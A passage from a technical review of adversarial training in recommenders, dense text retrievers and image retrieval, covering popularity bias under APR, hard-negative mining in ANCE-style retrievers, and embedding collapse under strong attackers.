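Merra traces the effect to how BPR and APR select their training pairs. Each pair combines an item the user chose, which is often popular, with one drawn at random from everything the user hasn't chosen. On Amazon, the most popular fifth of the catalogue received 57% of all purchases. In one pass through the data, an average item in that group therefore appears about 87 times as the chosen item and 30 times as the random one, so training raises its score far more often than it lowers it. An average long-tail item appears about 16 times as the chosen item and also 30 times as the random one, so training lowers its score more often than it raises it.

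Each push has a strength of $1 - \sigma(\text{lead})$, which is close to zero once the chosen item is well ahead. Under BPR, this soon limits the imbalance. After a few passes on Amazon, the strength was below 0.01 for more than 85% of pairs. APR restarts the uneven pushing by adding a second push, whose strength depends on the lead under attack. In the earlier example, the attack cuts the lead from 4 to 1.5, so the second push is about ten times as strong as the ordinary one (0.18 against 0.018). Even after 100 passes of APR on Amazon, fewer than 10% of the attacked pairs had a strength below 0.1.

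The counts alone don't prove this, because a rare item with a small lead may get a stronger push each time it appears as the chosen item. Merra therefore added up the strengths of the pushes during training on two datasets. The net push was upward for popular items and downward for long-tail ones, and the gap widened again when APR began. This supports the explanation, but a stronger test would keep APR's attacker and draw the random items in proportion to their popularity. Most of the extra bias should then disappear if the explanation is right.

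### Contrary results and remedies

The thesis also contains figures that complicate this account, in a chapter on recommenders that use product images. One of them, VBPR, uses ordinary training, and another, AMR, applies APR's adversarial training to a visual recommender. Merra did not design the experiment to compare their diversity, but the results for undefended VBPR and AMR allow a comparison at the top 20:

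| Dataset | Change in coverage | Change in average popularity | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Boys & Girls | −5% | −30% | −6% |
| Amazon Men | −32% | −20% | −44% |
| Pinterest | −16% | −16% | −50% |

Coverage fell again, but this time the recommended items became less popular on average and the share of long-tail items rose, so a fall in coverage does not always mean that popular items have taken over. The adversarially trained model seems to have concentrated on a smaller set of items that were not the bestsellers. Recall also fell sharply, which makes it hard to tell how much of this is due to adversarial training in general and how much to a poorly fitted model.

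Adversarial training aimed at rare items can also raise coverage. *POSIT* (2023) uses adversarial learning to find the kinds of items that form the long tail and promote them. It reports significantly better coverage on three large datasets, along with better overall performance.

Other methods change which items training pushes down. SPRec, described in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, trains a language-model recommender to prefer users' real choices over items that the model itself generated. Training pushes down hardest on the items the model is most likely to generate, which works against over-recommendation. This is close to an online attacker, since the negatives come from the current model. Karlis, Yıldırım and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Learning for Diversity-Aware Product Recommendations in Retail*, took a related approach at IKEA, adding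 contrastive training with carefully selected negatives. In offline and online tests, this raised coverage while preserving recommendation quality.

A defence can also work without changing how the recommender is trained. Merra placed a network in front of VBPR and AMR to remove adversarial noise from product images. This reduced the effect of most attacks, and the long-tail share rose by more than 4% on average. Accuracy usually fell slightly, but on Pinterest, VBPR lost about 20% of its recall at 20.

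### From items to documents

In document retrieval, the popular items would be documents relevant to many training queries. A retriever meets the conditions of Merra's explanation if it pairs these documents with random negatives and keeps raising their scores because an attacker keeps their margins over the negatives small. If it takes negatives from its own top results instead, training also more often lowers the scores of documents it ranks high too often, and the bias may shrink or reverse.

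Text encoders have another difference from matrix factorisation that should help rare documents. APR's recommender gives each item its own vector, which training adjusts directly using the pairs that contain that item. A text encoder computes every vector with the same network, so a document with no labelled queries can benefit from training on similar documents. The size of the losses on Yelp is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in a search engine.

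The attacks also differ in that APR's attacker shifts the vectors of genuine items, while a poisoning attacker adds a document. There may be no document that would produce APR's shifted vectors. Training against poisons pushes down the added document, which should rank low anyway, and this harms genuine documents only if their vectors are close to the poison's.

Coverage is still worth measuring in a hardened retriever. A developer can run a large, fixed set of queries before and after training and count the genuine documents that appear in at least one top-k. If that count fell sharply, users could no longer find some documents through those queries. A separate hit rate for documents that are relevant to few queries would show whether useful ones had disappeared.

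Neither figure shows whether one query's top-k has become more repetitive. The bookshop lists became more varied as coverage halved, but coverage can also rise while lists become more repetitive, if each query returns near-copies of a different document. Merra's measures all describe popularity or the spread of recommendations across users, so answering this question requires comparing the documents within each list, for example with $\mathrm{ILD}$. The similarities should come from a separate, fixed encoder, because adversarial training changes the defended encoder's distances, which could change the measured variety even if the documents stayed the same.

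## Dense retrievers that mine their own hard negatives

A ranker can find the hardest of IRGAN's thousand candidates without a generator, and a dual encoder can find the hardest of millions of documents by searching its index. Developers therefore often train dense retrievers (dual encoders built on pretrained language models) on negatives the retrievers find themselves.

Researchers built the systems below to improve search results or answers. Every score in this section measures relevance or answer accuracy on ordinary documents, not resistance to an attacker. But these systems run the attacker–defender loop on text at full scale, so they are good evidence on whether the loop becomes stable.

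### The loop in ANCE

Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2020) observe in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval* that a retriever learns almost nothing from random negatives, because only a few documents in a large collection are hard for any given query and a random batch almost never contains one. They found no overlap between random negatives and the 100 negatives that the model scored highest, compared with 15% overlap for negatives from BM25, a standard keyword-matching method.

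Their method, ANCE, takes the negatives from the model's own results.

1. The trainer first trains the model on BM25 negatives, as a warm-up.
2. The current model encodes every document, and the trainer builds an index from the vectors.
3. For each training query, the trainer retrieves the top 200 documents, removes those labelled relevant and draws a negative at random from the rest.
4. The trainer updates the model on such examples for 10,000 batches. Meanwhile, other processors encode the collection again with a recent copy of the model.
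5. The trainer switches to the new index and returns to step 3.

On MS MARCO, a collection of web passages with real search queries, ANCE reached a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 0.330. MRR is the average over queries of one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or zero if none is in the top 10. The same kind of model reached 0.261 when trained with random negatives, 0.299 with BM25 negatives and 0.311 with a mixture of the two. Switching to ANCE improved the first stage of a commercial search engine by 14% to 18%.

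In the min-max objective, the attacker's permitted set $\mathcal{A}(q)$ is now the collection without the labelled relevant documents. The defender performs the inner maximisation using its own scores, so the attacker has no separate parameters. Once the model has learned to demote one group of documents, its next search returns another, and in this sense the model is its own online attacker. The attack is mild because ANCE samples uniformly from the top 200 documents instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

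A retriever that mines its own hard negatives can only select existing documents, so it doesn't train on adversarial passages like those generated with HotFlip. Its low loss on mined negatives is therefore no evidence that it would rank such passages low.

### What a stale index does

Encoding the collection took 10 hours on one graphics processor, whereas building an index from the vectors took 10 seconds. Re-encoding everything after each model update would take too long, so the index always reflects an older model. If encoding runs continuously, each index is one refresh period old when it comes into use and almost two periods old when the next one replaces it.

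If the index were refreshed after every update and only the hardest negative were used, training would be ordinary minimisation of a worst-case loss, as in the $|x|$ example. When thousands of updates pass between refreshes, training is closer to the full-retraining schedule under which Balcan and colleagues' linear classifiers lost robustness.

Xiong and colleagues saw training fluctuate when they refreshed the index too rarely or set the learning rate too high. Refreshing every 5,000 batches made training smooth but required twice as many processors for encoding. When they refreshed every 10,000 batches, a suitable learning rate kept the fluctuations small. Both remedies limit how much the model changes between refreshes.

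Three document-retrieval runs, with index refreshes every 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 batches and different learning rates, reached a final NDCG between 0.58 and 0.60. But in passage retrieval, doubling the learning rate with the same refresh period cut final MRR from 0.33 to 0.29. These appear to be single runs, and a higher learning rate can do harm even with a fresh index, so the results don't isolate the effect of a stale index.

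### Forgetting across refreshes

*Reduce Catastrophic Forgetting of Dense Retrieval Training with Teleportation Negatives* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) tracks ANCE's results query by query, because an average over all queries can look steady while individual results change a great deal. After one episode, the paper's term for a refresh and the training that follows it, standard ANCE ranked the relevant passage lower than before for 20% to 30% of its training queries. Restarting the learning-rate schedule in every episode slowed learning but reduced this share to about 20%, except when the model first switched from BM25 negatives to its own.

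They call these queries forgotten, which is a strong word for a measure that counts any fall, however small. Some queries would probably slip between two versions of a model even if the negatives stayed the same. The changes in the negatives themselves are better evidence of instability, because they follow a pattern. Many documents that were hard negatives in one episode dropped out in the next and came back in the one after. One of their examples is the query "most popular breed of rabbit":

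| Episode | Group that appears among the hard negatives | Reciprocal rank after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | BM25 results | 0.14 |
| 2 | Pages about popular dog breeds | 0.08 |
| 3 | Pages about rabbits but not breeds | 0.13 |
| 4 | Pages about popular dog breeds | 0.11 |
| 5 | Pages about rabbits but not breeds | 0.13 |

The dog pages and the other rabbit pages each match half of the query. Training against the dog pages presumably makes the model rely more on the word "rabbit", which ranks the other rabbit pages higher, and training against those undoes the change. For a query about how long the Han dynasty lasted, the hard negatives swung in the same way between pages on the length of the Roman Empire and pages on Han achievements.

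This is the same cycling as in the ranking game with gibberish and synonym swaps, but in a trained text retriever. In that game, the outcome depended on whether one model could suppress both attacks. A dense retriever should be able to learn that a page must be about both rabbits and breeds, so storing old negatives ought to help.

### Momentum and lookahead negatives

ANCE-Tele, the method that Sun and colleagues propose, does store them. For episode $i$, a query $q$ and its relevant document $d^+$, the pool of negatives is

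$$D_i = \mathrm{ANN}_{i-1}(q) \;+\; \alpha\, D_{i-1} \;+\; \beta\, \mathrm{ANN}_{i-1}(d^+)$$

where $\mathrm{ANN}_{i-1}(\cdot)$ is the set of documents nearest to a given vector under the previous episode's model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are sampling weights, both 0.5. The first term is what ANCE uses.

The second term supplies momentum negatives, which come from the previous pool and in practice make up half of the new one. Because the previous pool also contains older negatives, about a quarter of the third episode's negatives date from the first. The model then trains on the dog pages and the rabbit pages together, so it can't lower its loss by forgetting one group.

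The third term supplies lookahead negatives, which are the neighbours of the relevant document. Training pulls the query towards that document and therefore towards its neighbours, which are likely to become the next hard negatives. The trainer can thus include them before the model starts to rank them too high. In the experiments, these neighbours covered 20% to 30% of the documents that would otherwise have been new negatives in the next episode. The extragradient method also uses lookahead, but it computes a trial step, whereas lookahead negatives take one extra index search per relevant document.

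Sun and colleagues tested the parts separately on MS MARCO, starting from either pretrained BERT, a general language model, or coCondenser, which has extra pretraining for retrieval. The figures are MRR after three episodes.

| Negatives | From BERT | From coCondenser |
|---|---|---|
| ANCE, with BM25 warm-up | 0.335 | 0.368 |
| Query neighbours only, no warm-up | 0.287 | 0.366 |
| Query neighbours and momentum | 0.356 | 0.386 |
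| Query neighbours and lookahead | 0.337 | 0.388 |
| All three (ANCE-Tele) | 0.360 | 0.391 |

Momentum made training more stable and lookahead made it faster. Changing either weight to 0.3 or 0.7 moved MRR by at most 0.002. Removing duplicates from the pool lowered MRR to 0.382, so giving extra weight to documents that more than one source supplies helps.

For 18.5% of training queries, ANCE-Tele still ranked the relevant passage lower after the second training episode than after the first. The share was 15.9% between the second and third episodes. These figures compare separately trained models, because ANCE-Tele restarts from the same pretrained weights in every episode. When Sun and colleagues instead carried the weights over from one episode to the next, the shares fell to 13.5% and 13.2%, and the final MRR was almost the same.

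Because of the restarts, the final model faces a static attacker. The first two episodes mainly supply negatives, which the trainer mines after a tenth of the usual training steps. The third episode trains the final model from beginning to end on one fixed pool of documents from three different models, which takes 23.5 of the 32 hours. A fixed pool works well for relevance because the collection doesn't react to the retriever, but a poisoner could optimise a new document against the finished model.

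### False negatives

Like IRGAN, all these methods treat unlabelled documents as irrelevant. Some of those documents may be relevant, because several of MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages may answer the same query and nobody can check them all.

A better miner finds more of these false negatives. Suppose a query has four relevant but unlabelled passages in a collection of a million. A negative drawn at random from the collection is one of them four times in a million. If a weak retriever places two of the four in its top 200, a random draw from those 200 is a false negative 1% of the time. A strong retriever that places all four there raises the rate to 2%, and if all four are in its top ten, drawing from those ten raises it to 40%. Contrastive training also pushes hardest on the highest-scoring negatives, so the model gets its strongest corrections for ranking relevant passages highly.

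Xiong and colleagues noticed the same gap in the labels used for testing. Nobody had judged 14.8% of the passages in ANCE's top ten on one benchmark, compared with 5.9% for BM25, because the judges had only seen the results of earlier systems. The benchmark counts unjudged passages as irrelevant. In a few of the cases where ANCE scored below BM25, the researchers thought the document ANCE had retrieved looked relevant.

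One remedy for false negatives is to filter them out. RocketQA, a retriever from 2021, uses a cross-encoder to discard mined negatives that look relevant. It reached an MRR of 0.370 on MS MARCO, compared with 0.330 for ANCE, but it also used extra training data and more negatives per batch, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the filter.

The retriever can also be trained by distillation, matching a cross-encoder's probabilities over a small set of documents instead of putting all the probability on the labelled one. Suppose the retriever gives 0.45 to the labelled document, 0.50 to an unlabelled relevant one and 0.05 to an irrelevant one. At a temperature of 1, the downward push on a document's score is the retriever's probability minus the target probability. With ordinary labels, the target for the unlabelled relevant document is 0, so the push is 0.50. If the cross-encoder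 gives that document 0.45, the push shrinks to 0.05.

Both remedies could backfire in a defence. If the cross-encoder wrongly scores a poisoned document as relevant, the filter removes it from the training set, and distillation teaches the retriever to rank it high. Developers can avoid this because they know which documents their own attacker made. They can exempt those documents from the filter and keep their hard labels, unless the attacker altered a document that is still relevant.

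### AR2: a retriever against a ranker

AR2, the system that outperformed IRGAN's training scheme when both used the same two networks, puts distillation into an adversarial game. A dual-encoder retriever with parameters $\theta$ selects a set of negatives $D^-$, and a cross-encoder ranker with parameters $\phi$ has to find the relevant document among them:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{D^- \sim G_\theta(q,\cdot)} \Big[\log p_\phi\big(d^+ \mid q;\, \{d^+\} \cup D^-\big)\Big]$$

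Here $G_\theta$ is the retriever's distribution over documents and $p_\phi$ is the ranker's softmax probability for the relevant document. The ranker is trained to raise this probability, and the retriever to lower it by selecting misleading documents.

To update the retriever, Zhang and colleagues compare the relevant document with one negative at a time. Suppose the ranker prefers the relevant document with probability 0.99 over one negative and 0.60 over another. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.01 and −0.51. The retriever is trained to minimise the expected logarithm, so it shifts probability towards the second negative. As in IRGAN, no gradient has to pass through the choice of a document, but here the trainer can sum the effect over all the sampled negatives instead of estimating it from single draws.

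Learning to mislead the ranker improves the retriever because a good ranker mainly mistakes documents that look relevant for the relevant one. It is very likely to make this mistake with an unlabelled relevant document, so AR2 rewards the retriever for ranking that document high, whereas ANCE would penalise it. Zhang and colleagues also argue that the ranker generalises better than the retriever and is less affected by wrong labels.

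The roles in this game are the reverse of what security needs. The retriever that users would query is the attacker, and only the ranker trains as a defender. A poisoned document that fooled the ranker would earn the same reward as a relevant one. The ranker did improve. When it reranked the trained retriever's top 100 on Natural Questions, it put a correct passage first for 65.6% of questions, compared with 61.1% for the ranker before adversarial training.

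After a warm-up for both models, training runs for ten rounds. In each round, the trainer updates the retriever on 1,500 batches, re-encodes the collection, and then updates the ranker on 500 batches. The negatives are 15 documents drawn at random from the retriever's top 100. Using one negative and no distillation lowered the retriever's top-5 rate from 77.3% to 76.4% but cut the time per batch to a third.

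The penalty that keeps AR2's retriever from concentrating on a few documents is a distillation term, the cross-entropy between the ranker's probabilities and the retriever's:

$$J_R = H\big(p_\phi(\cdot \mid q; D),\; p_\theta(\cdot \mid q; D)\big), \qquad D = \{d^+\} \cup D^-$$

The term is small only if the retriever gives substantial probability to every document that the ranker considers plausible. Zhang and colleagues measured the spread of probability as the entropy over the top 15 documents, which was 2.10 with the term and 1.70 without it. If they used natural logarithms, these values correspond to an even spread over about eight documents with the term and five or six without it.

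Removing the term had a modest effect on accuracy. The share of questions with a correct passage in first place fell from 58.7% to 57.8%, and the top-100 rate stayed at 90.1%. Most of the rise in the top-5 rate, from 69.7% for the warm-up retriever to 77.9%, remained without the term. The entropy describes how the retriever distributes probability, not how varied the listed documents are.

Zhang and colleagues report a gradual rise over the rounds, with more than half of the retriever's gain in the first round. They don't describe any cycling, but they plot only the average top-5 rate, and Sun and colleagues found that ANCE's averages hid much larger swings in single queries. Counting losses query by query after each round would better test whether the game had settled.

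### Several retrievers against one ranker

AR2's ranker is a cross-encoder, which is too slow to search the collection itself, so it receives only the documents that one retriever finds. In *Towards Robust Ranker for Text Retrieval*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2023) argue that even a well-trained retriever rarely finds documents hard enough for a cross-encoder on its own. Their system, R²anker, takes negatives from three retrievers: BM25, the dense retriever coCondenser, and SPLADE, which learns a weight for each word.

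The objective is the same as AR2's, except that the negatives come from a joint distribution over the retrievers:

$$P(d \mid q) = \prod_{j} P(d \mid q;\, \theta_j)$$

Zhou and colleagues expect this to give more varied negatives, but the formula, taken literally, multiplies the retrievers' probabilities and so favours documents they agree on. A document with probability 0.2 under all three retrievers scores 0.008. One with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.001 scores only 0.00025, although two retrievers rate it much higher. A mixture that drew from each retriever separately would fit their argument better.

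They also expect several retrievers to reduce the harm from false negatives. Each retriever mistakes different unlabelled documents for negatives, so the ranker is less likely to learn any one retriever's pattern of errors. "Robust" in the title refers to handling both this label noise and hard negatives.

When R²anker reranked BM25's top 1,000 passages on MS MARCO, it scored an MRR of 0.411, compared with 0.401 for the best earlier ranker. With 50 candidates from better retrievers, it scored 0.433, compared with 0.419. A retriever distilled from R²anker scored 0.005 higher than AR2's. The systems compared here differ in more than the number of retrievers.

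A defender might want to train against several attackers for the same reason that Tramèr and Boneh trained image classifiers on several kinds of change. The security equivalent would combine different ways of making poisoned documents, such as HotFlip and a document generator, whereas BM25, coCondenser and SPLADE all select from the same genuine documents.

### CARL: useless documents for a text generator

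In a RAG system, the defender can also be the language model that writes the answer. *Compete to Complete* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses AR2's objective in CARL, with a text generator replacing the ranker. The generator should learn to pick out the useful document and answer from it, while the retriever supplies documents that make this difficult.

CARL's training procedure only partly matches its objective. The retriever trains on the documents most similar to the query. The trainer then updates the index and trains the generator on the least similar documents, although they are labeled hard negatives in the objective. In a collection as broad as Wikipedia, those would have almost nothing to do with the question, and a language model should be able to ignore them easily. The generator's own answers, which CARL adds to the collection as pseudo-documents, are probably much harder to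 ignore. Neither case tests what happens when an outsider plants a plausible false document.

CARL averaged 64.7 over seven datasets covering question answering, fact checking, filling in facts about named entities, and dialogue. The best earlier method, which trains a language model to tolerate noisy retrieval, averaged 62.0. In most of the comparisons, the systems shared a retriever and a seven-billion-parameter generator. Removing CARL's distillation term, which is like AR2's, lowered its average to 62.6, a larger effect than the term had in AR2. The biggest loss was on zsRE, one of the two entity datasets, where accuracy dropped from 81.7% to 76.0%.

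Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated the effects of competition and cooperative training in CARL. The distillation term is cooperative and accounts for most of CARL's lead, so the case for the adversarial part is weak.

They also tracked four datasets over up to 12 rounds. Most gains levelled off around the tenth round, and performance then fell slightly on three datasets. They suggest that too many rounds may fit the system to its own adversarial patterns. This resembles robust overfitting, but they measured performance on ordinary questions, so we can't tell from the decline whether the generator also became easier to mislead.

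## Image retrieval: collapse under a full-strength attacker

The retrievers that mine their own negatives train only on genuine documents. In image retrieval, researchers can also train on altered images, because PGD can modify an image within a per-pixel budget and produce a new attack at every training step. Several groups that tried this found the full min-max attacker too strong. Their encoders underwent embedding collapse, mapping nearly all images to the same place and making the ranking useless, instead of learning to resist the attacker.

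### Reversing a triplet

Most of these systems train with the triplet loss. A triplet consists of an anchor $a$, which acts as the query, a positive $p$ from the same class, and a negative $n$ from another class. The encoder turns each image into a vector of length 1. If $d$ is the distance between two vectors, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + \gamma\big)$$

The margin $\gamma$, often 0.2, is how much closer the positive must be than the negative. If the distances are 0.5 to the positive and 0.9 to the negative, the positive is closer by 0.4 and the loss is zero. If an attacker alters the images so that the distances become 0.8 and 0.6, the negative is closer and the loss rises to 0.4.

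In *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020) give the example of a seller who alters a product photograph to raise its rank, or a competitor's to lower it. They tested such attacks on Stanford Online Products (SOP), a set of 120,000 eBay photographs. Changing each pixel by at most 1% of the brightness range moved images, on average, from the middle of the ranking for a chosen query to the top. The opposite attack moved images from an average of 1.9% of the way down the ranking to 99.7%.

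### How collapse lowers the loss

Zhou and Patel (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning*, define the hardness of a triplet as $H = d(a,p) - d(a,n)$. It lies between −2 and 2, and the loss is $H + \gamma$ whenever that is positive. If the encoder maps every image to one point, all distances are zero, so $H$ is zero and every triplet has a loss of $\gamma$. The attacker can't raise this loss, because altering an image no longer moves its vector.

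The encoder can therefore limit its loss to 0.2 without telling any images apart. In the example above, this would halve the loss under attack. There is also a smooth path to collapse. Suppose the encoder shrinks all distances by a factor $s$, including those under attack. The loss on a triplet that still violates the margin becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \gamma + sH$$

With an attacked hardness of 0.2, the loss falls from 0.40 to 0.30 when the distances halve, and to 0.20 when they reach zero. With an attacked hardness of −0.1, shrinking the distances raises the loss from 0.10 towards 0.20, so training favours spreading the vectors out. Over a whole batch, whether shrinking lowers the loss depends on the average hardness of the triplets whose loss is above zero. If the attacker keeps that average positive, each update can lower the loss by shrinking the space further.

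In *Collapse-Aware Triplet Decoupling for Adversarially Robust Image Retrieval*, Tian, Lin and colleagues (2024) observed this collapse when they trained against an unrestricted attacker. The average distance between images fell drastically, and positives were no longer reliably closer to the anchor than negatives.

Collapse also limits the loss under InfoNCE, though possibly at a higher value. When all scores are equal, the loss is $\log(1+N)$ for $N$ negatives, or 4.6 with 100 negatives. At a temperature of 0.05, a single poison must score 0.23 above the relevant document to push the loss past that value. If the poison is the only negative, any lead is enough. A large set of clean negatives should therefore make collapse less likely, though this follows from arithmetic and is not an experimental result.

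### Training on a weaker attacker

Zhou and colleagues first tried the standard min-max method, but the training loss diverged, possibly because the attacks were too strong. Training converged after they switched to an attacker that pushes each image's vector as far as possible from its original position, in any direction. This attacker doesn't try to reverse the triplet, and may even move a positive closer to the anchor.

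The table shows results for an attacker who raises an image's rank for one query. Each position is given as a percentage of the way down the ranked list, and an unaltered image averages 50%. Recall at 1 is the share of unaltered queries whose nearest image belongs to the right class.

| Dataset | Budget (brightness from 0 to 1) | Recall at 1, before → after defence | Attacked position, undefended | Attacked position, defended |
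|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.3 | 99.1% → 98.3% | 2.1% | 30.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.3 | 88.8% → 79.6% | 1.3% | 32.5% |
| SOP | 0.01 | 63.1% → 46.4% | 0.0% | 7.5% |
| SOP | 0.06 | 63.1% → 46.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

On the two small datasets, the defence blocks much of the attack. On SOP, it lowers recall by 17 points, and an attacker with the larger budget still moves the image almost to the top of the ranking.

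*Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (2021) proposes a more focused attacker, which leaves the anchor unchanged and pulls the positive and negative together. If they meet, the hardness is zero and the loss equals the margin, so even a fully successful attack produces no higher a loss than collapse would. The drawback, according to Zhou and Patel, is that the encoder learns little unless the attack brings the two images together, which takes many steps.

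### Stopping the attack at a chosen hardness

Zhou and Patel let the attacker aim directly at a higher loss but stop it partway. It minimises

$$\max\big(0,\; H_D - H(\tilde a, \tilde p, \tilde n)\big)^2$$

where $H_D$ is the target hardness and the tildes mark altered images. One update goes as follows.

1. The trainer draws a triplet and chooses $H_D$.
2. The attacker alters all three images by PGD, in steps of 1/255 and within a budget of 8/255 per pixel. Each step has the same direction as in a full-strength attack.
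3. Once the hardness passes $H_D$, the objective is zero and the attack stops. A triplet that was already harder stays unchanged.
4. The trainer updates the encoder on the resulting triplet.

If $H_D$ equals the triplet's own hardness, the attacker changes nothing and training is ordinary. If $H_D$ is 2, the upper limit, the attacker uses all its steps and training is fully min-max.

Zhou and Patel took $H_D$ from a second, unaltered triplet to find out how hard the attacks could be without causing collapse. They sampled the first and second triplets with five strategies, from random choice to the hardest negative in the batch. On CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, training collapsed with 10 of the 20 combinations of two different strategies. None of the five strategies caused collapse in ordinary training. Adversarial training also never collapsed when the targets came from semi-hard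 triplets, in which the positive is closer to the anchor than the negative is, but by less than the margin.

Tests with fixed hardness targets locate the threshold more precisely. Recall at 1 on CUB was 37.8% with a target of −0.2 and 36.8% with −0.1, but 0.8% with 0. This agrees with the formula for shrinking distances, in which shrinking stops raising the loss at zero hardness. A target of 0 also tends to push average hardness above zero, because some triplets start out harder than the target and the attacker's last step can overshoot.

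The collapsed model still scored well on robustness. Zhou and Patel combine the results of ten attacks into one robustness score, where higher is better. The collapsed model scored 29.7, compared with 6.2 for an undefended model trained on the same kind of triplets and 33.8 for the model with a target of −0.1. Attacks can't move vectors that don't depend on the image, so a robustness score means little without the recall on unaltered images.

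### Raising the hardness during training

Zhou and Patel suspected that strong attacks early in training would keep the encoder from learning a useful space, while weak attacks late in training would leave it vulnerable. They therefore tied the target to the loss $\ell$ of the previous update. With their settings, the rule reduces to

$$H_D = -\min(\ell, \gamma)$$

The target stays at −0.2 while the loss is 0.2 or more, and rises to −0.05 if the loss falls to 0.05. In practice the target rarely rose above −0.1. They attribute this to the difficulty of the optimisation, but the rule itself also favours that value. If the attacker hit its target exactly on every triplet, the next loss would be 0.2 minus the last one, so the loss could stay constant only at 0.1, which gives a target of −0.1.

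Unsurprisingly, then, a fixed target of −0.1 does about as well. With 32 attack steps on CUB, it gave a recall of 34.7% and a robustness score of 37.0, compared with 36.5% and 35.9 for the schedule. Controlling the hardness at all brings a larger gain than scheduling it. The next table compares the scheduled version with the earlier defences, all with 32 attack steps. Each cell gives recall at 1 in per cent, then the robustness score.

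| Dataset | Undefended | Largest shift (2020) | Positive and negative together (2021) | Scheduled hardness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 53.9 / 3.8 | 8.5 / 5.3 | 27.5 / 33.9 | 36.5 / 35.9 |
| CARS (196 car models) | 62.5 / 3.6 | 30.7 / 7.3 | 43.4 / 38.6 | 62.3 / 44.9 |
| SOP | 62.9 / 4.0 | 46.0 / 31.7 | 47.5 / 50.8 | 47.7 / 61.8 |

Zhou and Patel acknowledge that much of the recall comes from training on triplets with both hard positives and hard negatives, while the other models in the table used random triplets. When they trained the 2021 defence on the harder triplets, its recall on CUB rose to 39.4% but its robustness score fell to 24.2, so the triplets don't explain the whole improvement.

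The ten test attacks have different aims from the training attack, such as raising one image's rank or pushing the right answer out of the top four. The scores are some evidence against attack overfitting, but every test attack relies on gradients and alters pixels. Zhou and Patel argue that adversarial training doesn't mask gradients, and that attackers without access to the model could therefore do no more damage than those with it. Tramèr and Boneh's digit classifiers are a counterexample, because adversarial training caused them to mask gradients.

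### Why another group saw no collapse

*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning* (Panum, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that min-max training works for image retrieval. An image's loss depends on the other images it is compared with, so an exact attacker would have to alter the whole dataset jointly. Because that is impractical, the paper's attacker alters one image in each pair or triplet separately.

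They used the triplet loss and a contrastive loss, which pulls pairs from the same class together and pushes other pairs at least 1 apart. The table gives recall at 1 as a percentage, averaged over five random seeds, first for ordinary training and then for adversarial training.

| Dataset and loss | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| SOP, contrastive | 71.8 → 66.7 | 0.7 → 53.6 |
| SOP, triplet | 69.6 → 64.0 | 0.2 → 39.3 |
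| CARS, contrastive | 74.0 → 72.1 | 1.4 → 35.7 |
| CARS, triplet | 74.0 → 71.9 | 0.7 → 36.2 |
| CUB, contrastive | 59.1 → 58.2 | 3.9 → 20.3 |
| CUB, triplet | 59.3 → 53.4 | 4.0 → 16.9 |

These are real gains with modest drawbacks, but they may not contradict the reports of collapse, because the attacker was much weaker than Zhou and Patel's. The attacker's budget was 0.01 (about 2.5/255), less than a third of theirs. It took one gradient step instead of up to 32, and it altered only the positive.

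Each altered image adds to the possible change in hardness. Suppose an attack can move any altered image's vector by 0.1, and the triplet starts at a hardness of −0.2. Altering only the positive can raise the hardness to −0.1 at most, and shrinking doesn't help the encoder at that level. Altering all three images can change each of the two distances by 0.2, which raises the hardness to 0.2. If tripling the budget also tripled the movement, altering all three could raise the hardness to 1.0.

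But altering fewer images does not prevent collapse by itself. Tian and colleagues trained one encoder against attacks on the anchor alone and another against attacks on the positive and negative, both with a budget of 8/255. Without a limit on hardness, recall at 1 on CUB fell to 7.8% and 4.4%, respectively. They did not test attacks on the positive alone.

The learning rate is another plausible explanation. Panum and colleagues used $10^{-6}$, a thousandth of Zhou and Patel's. Their training on CUB made about 7,900 updates, and the optimiser, Adam, typically changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate per update, so probably no weight moved more than about 0.01 from its pretrained value. The encoder may have had too little time to collapse, and early stopping may also have helped.

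Sampling looks less important. Panum and colleagues chose negatives at varied distances from the anchor to keep training stable, but Zhou and Patel's encoder collapsed with the same sampling when the target hardness was too high. The contrastive loss may help, because a collapsed encoder has a loss of 1 for each negative pair, compared with 0.2 per triplet under the triplet loss. This can't be the whole explanation, since Panum and colleagues' triplet models didn't collapse either.

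The two groups also tested against attacks of different strengths, so the 53.6% doesn't show a stronger defence. Panum and colleagues used five attack steps within their smaller budget. On SOP, their triplet model had a recall of 39.3% under this weaker attack. Zhou and Patel's scheduled version had almost the same recall, 38.6%, under a 32-step attack with the larger budget. The two groups' networks differed too, and Panum and colleagues' recall on unaltered images was much higher.

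Min-max training is probably stable when the attacker is weak enough or the encoder changes slowly enough. Neither paper separates these factors. A direct test would be to raise Panum and colleagues' budget to 8/255 with everything else fixed, then repeat the run with a higher learning rate.

### Bunched vectors and misleading scores

Tian and colleagues try to use a stronger attacker without causing collapse. They measure hardness with more weight on the images nearest the anchor, because they found that this gives earlier warning. The attack stops when the measure reaches zero. The attacker alters the positive and negative in one batch and the anchor in the next. On CUB, their method matched the 34.9% recall of Zhou and Patel's best version and raised the robustness score from 36.0 to 38.6, with half the attack steps and 15% less training time.

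The encoder's vectors were tightly bunched but hadn't collapsed. On CUB, the average distance was 0.29 between images of different species and 0.23 between images of the same species, whereas two random directions in a space of this size are about 1.41 apart. The vectors on SOP were more spread out, with average distances of 0.66 between images of different products and 0.44 between images of the same product.

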